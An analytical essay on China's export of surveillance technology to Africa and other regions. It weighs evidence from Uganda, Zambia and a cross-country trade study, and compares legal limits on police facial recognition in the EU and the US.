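Governments could almost certainly have obtained spyware without China. Ethiopia bought programs from a British-German company, an Italian one and an Israeli one to spy on journalists and opponents, some of them abroad. The US National Security Agency trained Ethiopian intelligence officers to intercept communications, in an operation that began in 2002 to watch Somalia, Sudan and Yemen. A former head of the agency behind most of Ethiopia's digital repression told Feldstein that the Americans were wrong to suspect China's hand in everything. "We were searching the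 best technologies from every part of the world," he said. Other African governments had the same choice. DW reported that Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found traces of the Israeli program Pegasus in seven African countries, including Uganda and Zambia.

Whole-city camera systems are a different market. Feldstein counted nine African countries that were installing safe city systems in 2020, and Chinese firms, particularly Huawei, were building all of them. Some buyers elsewhere had alternatives. Greitens notes that IBM had smart city projects in three Philippine cities, and wealthy neighbourhoods in South Africa run private camera networks with Australian and Israeli software. These customers have money, or governments that Western companies are happy to deal with. Zimbabwe had neither. American sanctions made it legally risky for Western companies to sell to its government, and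 Feldstein argues that Chinese companies gave it capabilities it would otherwise have struggled to get.

The leaked files of Geedge Networks, which became public in 2025, list Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as customers for the company's version of the Great Firewall. Pakistan had already been filtering its internet with equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company, and Geedge took over after Sandvine left the country in 2023. Pakistan therefore wanted filtering before it had a Chinese supplier. Without Geedge, though, Sandvine's departure might have forced the government to cut back its filtering. A Chinese seller can make a difference even in a market it did not create, because it is willing to keep selling when other companies leave.

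Without Chinese suppliers, most governments could still have hacked particular people's phones. Fewer could have afforded thousands of networked cameras, and governments under sanctions might not have found a seller.

### What the loans and lessons change

*Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, the largest recent survey of the African trade, gives a better idea of what Chinese finance pays for. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published it in March 2026. Members of the African Digital Rights Network, a group of activists and academics, wrote it with funding from the Open Society Foundation. It examines systems that recognise faces or number plates in public places in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

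The 11 governments had spent at least $2 billion, according to the institute's summary in IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). The total is a minimum because the researchers found no spending figures for two of the countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine. Nigeria had spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million, together over half the known total. Mauritius, a stable democracy, had spent about $350 for each of its 1.3 million people, so insecure autocrats are not the only buyers.

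Nyabiage reports in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries. South Korean, Israeli and American firms also sell surveillance equipment in Africa, but the researchers found that Chinese companies supplied and financed the vast majority of the smart city systems. Wairagala Wakabi, who edited the survey with Tony Roberts, described the usual offer in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*. A government gets cameras, software, data analysis, training and continuing technical support in one package, often with a loan from a bank linked to the Chinese state. The loan makes the system affordable at first, but the government then depends on the seller for maintenance and upgrades.

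Such terms affect how much a government buys, how soon, and how easily it can change supplier, but they do not determine whom the police watch. The survey's evidence suggests that the buyers decide that. Zambia and Senegal invested heavily although, in the researchers' judgement, neither faced a terrorist threat or a serious crime problem. In Mozambique, the cameras were reportedly installed where the opposition was strong. These cases count against the idea that crime explains demand, but the demand still came from the governments that bought the systems.

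Governments that buy the systems are also responsible for the laws that should restrain their police. Wakabi said that none of the 11 countries had a legal framework that could balance security against basic rights. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* adds that almost all of them lacked a dedicated law on public cameras, facial recognition or AI, and that independent oversight bodies were missing. The researchers want governments to pass such laws and write limits on data sharing into their contracts.

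Buyers can get better terms when their own citizens or legislators press for them. After Maltese citizens objected to facial recognition in a Huawei project, its director promised that the company would not operate the equipment or have direct access to it, even for technical support. After legislators in the Philippines raised questions, the interior secretary assured them that only Filipinos would handle the data. Most of the studies Hicks reviewed likewise treat the quality of a country's government as the main influence on whether it uses the technology for repression.

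Every country in the survey bought from Chinese companies, so the survey cannot show how much Chinese involvement adds to this, or whether governments with equally weak laws would have behaved better with American or Korean cameras and no training from China.

Jili and Gagliardone both reject the idea of an exported model, but they do not consider Chinese support neutral. China lends to governments and asks few political questions, so its support strengthens the state against private companies and civil society, even in a democracy such as Kenya. Jili stressed in 2026 that China sells loans, infrastructure, training and technical assistance together, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes. The two sides are closer on this point than their slogans suggest, because governments ask for more control over their people and China supplies it at their request.

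Once a government has bought surveillance tools, training probably matters more than finance. Feldstein argues that the tools lose much of their value in countries without disciplined forces and well-trained people to interpret the information. If he is right, foreign instructors and on-site technicians could make the most difference in those countries, by supplying skills the police lack. Uganda's security services had owned their spyware for almost two years when, according to the officials, Huawei's technicians used it to get into Bobi Wine's messages.

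## What the trade does to democracies

Chin warns that in weak democracies, an elected leader can buy a surveillance system to fight crime and then use it to disable the opposition. In October 2022 he told Kuo that incumbents can set up "de facto authoritarian regimes" this way, and that Museveni had done it with Huawei's system. He also warns about established democracies. China tells governments that the technology makes people safer and that each government should be free to use it as it likes, and Chin thinks the United States and its allies have no agreed answer.

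### Uganda's elections

Uganda is an awkward example of the first warning because it was hardly a democracy when the cameras arrived. Museveni had ruled since 1986, and his government had already bought spyware from an Anglo-German company. Huawei's system could at most have helped to preserve his kind of government, which is the more modest claim Chin made to Byler.

Uganda's opposition expected the police to misuse the cameras. Ingrid Turinawe, a leader of the country's largest opposition party at the time, called the project "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us" in BusinessLive's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). Opposition leaders also thought the police were too corrupt and overstretched to catch many criminals with the footage.

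In November 2020 the police arrested Bobi Wine, by then a presidential candidate, for drawing a crowd in breach of Covid-19 rules. Protests broke out, and the security forces put them down over two days with teargas, beatings and live bullets. At least 54 people died, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). The police then searched for people who had taken part. Officials confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped find some of the more than 836 suspects arrested, according to a Quartz report copied in the AI Incident Database, an online archive of harms involving AI.

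This is the best evidence for Chin's claim because it comes from the police and concerns the cameras, whereas the 2018 break-in to Wine's messages relied on spyware. But "some" could mean ten people or several hundred, and Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* left out the word and linked the cameras to all 836. The security forces had also put down the protests before the police searched for suspects. The fear of being identified later may keep people away from the next protest. That could be the system's greatest value to Museveni, but the effect is very hard to measure.

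Chin told Gaslit Nation that Museveni used the system to track the opposition and "to sort of shut down their ability to campaign". Most of what Human Rights Watch recorded during the campaign was cruder. Police fired teargas at rallies, which they could find without facial recognition. They arrested another candidate, Patrick Amuriat, at least five times and detained scores of Wine's supporters, 49 of whom faced charges in a military court. The government blocked social media two days before the vote of 14 January 2021, and a day later it cut off the internet for five days. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda*, a review of that year, adds that restrictions on sites such as Twitter lasted a month.

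The electoral commission gave Museveni 58.67 per cent and Wine 34.83. ICTJ's *A Recipe for Violence* cites credible reports of widespread vote-rigging and ballot-stuffing, and the top American diplomat for Africa called the election "fundamentally flawed". Chin treats the victory as a sign that the system worked. But if officials rigged the count, the result is weak evidence of what voters wanted and even weaker evidence of the cameras' effect.

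Museveni won again in January 2026, officially with 71 per cent. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda’s President Museveni Declared Winner in Elections Amid Repression* (2026) describes much the same methods as five years earlier. Security officers reportedly beat and arrested hundreds of people at opposition rallies, and the government suspended at least ten non-governmental organisations and shut down the internet two days before the vote. The only cameras it mentions seem to be Wine's own, which he said officers switched off when they surrounded his house. He escaped and was still in hiding on 20 January. That was embarrassing for a government with thousands of cameras, although street cameras are little help in finding someone who stays indoors.

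The repression continued after the election. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) reports that the army was seizing government critics and holding them incommunicado in July. The UN human rights office had received more reports of enforced disappearances and torture since the vote, according to Global Issues' *Fear grows as freedoms shrink in Uganda* (2026).

The police may well have kept using the cameras against the opposition, as digital activists said in DW's *Who benefits from China's surveillance technology?* (2023). But Museveni would probably have stayed in power without Huawei's system, because he also had soldiers, control of the internet and an electoral commission that declared him the winner.

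### Presidents who lost

In 2019, the office of Zambia's President Lungu turned to Huawei technicians for help against the Koswe bloggers. Lungu still had his cyber squad at the presidential election two years later, and users lost access to WhatsApp and other social media on polling day. He lost to Hakainde Hichilema by about 59 per cent to 39, and conceded.

Lungu had also presided over a default on the country's foreign debt in November 2020, which surveillance could not hide from voters. The surveillance may still have done harm, because the arrests could have frightened other critics into silence and narrowed Hichilema's margin of victory. But Lungu's defeat counts against the idea that these tools can keep an unpopular leader in office while voters can still remove him. Mauritius and Senegal, which had both spent heavily on smart city systems, also voted out their governing parties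 in 2024.

The comparison with Uganda suggests that surveillance protects a ruler best when he already controls the army and the vote count. If so, Chin's first warning is most relevant to countries that have already lost much of their democracy. But a few elections are too small a sample to settle this, and the countries differ in many other ways.

### What the trade figures show

The largest statistical study of the question is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They first checked the 1,300 sources behind the Carnegie Endowment's 2019 survey of AI surveillance and confirmed that 313 described an actual sale between countries. They then searched the websites and press coverage of other surveillance AI companies, including 2,878 listed in a financial database. Software identified the seller, buyer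 and date of each sale, and people checked the results.

The search found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 and the United States in 215. The deals include sales to private companies, so the data cover more than police systems, but the main results are similar for smart city deals alone. The economists knew the price of only about 5 per cent of the deals. They mostly test whether one country sold the technology to another, rather than how many deals it made, because that is easier to compare with trade in other technologies. They limit the analysis to the 100 largest economies because they found few deals outside that group.

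They divided the buyers by Polity score, a common rating of how democratic a country is, and put autocracies and weak democracies in one group. A country might buy Chinese cameras because it buys a lot from China in general, so they compared surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics. Relative to those other exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Chinese aid did not explain the difference. Bans by some American companies on sales to certain customers do not seem to explain it either, because the Chinese pattern was already present, though weaker, before the first of those bans in 2018.

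It is easy to exaggerate China's tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies, because its deals were split almost equally between them and mature democracies. An average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 deals with Chinese sellers, compared with 1.6 for an average mature democracy. Mature democracies, which tend to be richer, bought far more surveillance AI overall, averaging 18.2 deals to the others' 8.5. China is unusual in making more deals, on average, with the governments that buy less from everyone else.

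The economists next looked at unrest, using a database of news reports that counts protests and violence as well as milder events such as threats and demands. Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when unrest rose by one standard deviation. The economists found no similar pattern in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States or of other Chinese technologies. Imports did not rise before the unrest, which the economists take as a sign that unrest causes the purchases.

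That is plausible, and it matches Museveni's request for Chinese help during the protests of 2017. But the timing is a little odd, because Uganda took about a year to get from that request to a signed contract, while the study finds extra purchases only in the year of the unrest. Some of those purchases must already have been under discussion. The estimates are also imprecise, and the smallest falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

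The finding closest to Chin's first warning is that elections got worse in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. The economists measured how election quality changed in 46 autocracies and weak democracies between the mid-2000s and about 2020, using an index that covers harassment of the opposition, media bias, violence and the presence of monitors. A one-standard-deviation increase in purchases during high-unrest years went with a fall of 0.53 to 0.70 points, depending on the controls. This is a large fall, since the index has a standard deviation of 0.6 among countries of this type. Only one of 21 heavier buyers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 lighter buyers, but this comparison is fragile because only six countries made that transition.

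None of this shows that the imports damaged the elections. A ruler who wants more control may harass the opposition, put pressure on the press and buy cameras within a few years. The purchases and the decline would then coincide even if the cameras had no effect. The economists accept this and suggest that the two may be "joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control". Purchases of Chinese weapons follow unrest in a similar way, which is what we would expect if rulers were strengthening all their means of coercion at once.

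Uganda fits this explanation well. Museveni moved to abolish the presidential age limit in 2017 and his security forces beat Wine in 2018, before Huawei had installed most of the cameras. To isolate the cameras' effect, researchers would need to compare governments that got them with governments that didn't, for reasons unrelated to their political plans. Two similar countries that both sought loans for cameras, when a bank refused only one of them, would make a better comparison than a country that wanted cameras and one that didn't.

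When autocracies and weak democracies bought American surveillance AI in years of unrest, their elections also got worse, by 0.54 to 0.68 points. That estimate is almost the same size as the one for Chinese purchases, but less certain. If the technology does cause harm, it may not matter much who made it. Chin's view that Chinese equipment was no better for suppressing an opposition is consistent with this. China would then contribute to the problem mainly through how much it sells to such governments and the lessons that come with the sale.

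The study found no clear link between Chinese imports and worse elections in mature democracies. This is only partly reassuring, because an index of elections would not show whether police used facial recognition to build files on protesters.

### Democracies as users and sellers

Chin's second warning centers on that kind of misuse. He told CBS News that there was no "coherent Western vision or democratic vision" of how to use these technologies. He blames this partly on Silicon Valley, which has long presented loose handling of personal data as necessary for innovation. He also thinks Americans dislike regulation almost as much as they say they love privacy.

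Chin told Democracy Paradox that police departments across the United States, including those in New York and Los Angeles, were already using or testing this kind of surveillance technology, and that some authorities had tried to identify protesters with facial recognition. Police in states that had banned abortion were asking companies such as Google who had searched for abortions or visited a clinic. He pointed out that police could use the same method to find illegal gun buyers under a strict gun law. He thinks American police find such systems as tempting as police in Kampala or Beijing do, because the tools make their work easier.

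Democracies may feel the same attraction, but they face different restraints. An American suspect can usually challenge the evidence in court, and a newspaper can report how the police obtained it. These checks often come late. Lin, who lives in Singapore, told Gaslit Nation that the police there had used data from a Covid-19 check-in system in a murder case, although the system was introduced for public health. The public found out only because an opposition politician asked about it in Parliament.

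Chin's European examples are less detailed. He says local police in France and Germany have bought Chinese systems, but doesn't say which ones or how they used them. Both countries are on Greitens's list. The purchases show that Chinese companies can find customers in established democracies, but they are not evidence of harm.

An obvious objection to Chin's focus on China is that American and Israeli companies supply such tools too. American companies also helped build the Chinese system. According to Lin, Sun Microsystems and Cisco showed their products at Chinese police fairs around 2000, alongside Nortel of Canada and Siemens of Germany. Intel and Nvidia later sold chips to Chinese surveillance companies, Western Digital and Seagate sold them hard drives, and American investors funded the start-ups. Chin told Kuo that Americans had helped create the global market for digital surveillance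 through the War on Terror.

He therefore accepts most of the objection. He replied in March 2023 that the main reason for writing the book "wasn't actually to criticize China". He and Lin wanted people in democracies to understand what was happening in China and use that knowledge at home. This answers a charge of hypocrisy well, but it also weakens the case for treating the spread of surveillance as a Chinese project. Much of what worries him in the United States could happen even if China exported nothing.

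American policy has concentrated on Chinese companies. Washington put dozens of them on a trade blacklist, with mixed results. Lin said that the listing of SenseTime covered only its Beijing subsidiary, which left the one in Shanghai free to buy American chips. Such restrictions affect who can build surveillance systems, but they don't limit how American police use them. Of the 23 American sellers in the economists' data, three had published their own bans on sales to certain customers. IBM refused to sell to certain types of regime, Microsoft to police departments and Google to any government.

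### The law in Europe and the United States

In October 2022 Chin said that the European Union had put privacy first and was considering an outright ban on real-time surveillance. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has prohibited police since February 2025 from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for particular victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

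The Act is looser about recorded footage, classing facial recognition of recordings as "high-risk" rather than banning it. Police may not search recordings indiscriminately, without any link to a crime, and they generally need authorisation. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, while leaving the ban on live recognition in place. The Ugandan police seem to have used their cameras in November 2020 largely to find people after the protests, and in Europe much of that work would fall under the looser rules.

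The European Union's AI Act comes close to the democratic account that Chin found missing. It lets police use live facial recognition for a few stated purposes, with permission from an independent authority. The Act is less useful as an answer to China's exports, because it does not stop European companies from selling abroad what European police may not use. Separate export controls do cover some surveillance technology. Chin also said Britain was restraining facial recognition, but British police have since expanded their use of live systems.

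Chin complained in 2023 that the United States had no general federal privacy law, and it still had none at the start of 2026. Comprehensive bills failed in Congress in 2022 and 2024. Chin said the closest thing to such a law was the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, which he called "a very limited right". States and cities have made their own rules, which he described to Kuo as a "grab bag" of approaches. San Francisco, for example, banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019.

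A federal privacy law would probably settle less than Chin implies. The 2022 and 2024 bills targeted companies and exempted government agencies. Such a law could reduce the search and location data that companies keep, leaving police less to request in an abortion case. But Congress would have to pass a separate law to govern when police may run a protester's face through a database.

Chin's second warning therefore still applies to the United States, but much less to the European Union. A better Western example probably wouldn't have changed Museveni's mind, since he had his own reasons to buy. Such an example could help more in countries like Malta and the Philippines, where public objections had already led to promises about who would handle the equipment or the data. Critics there could have pointed to an established rule and asked for limits on the police as well.
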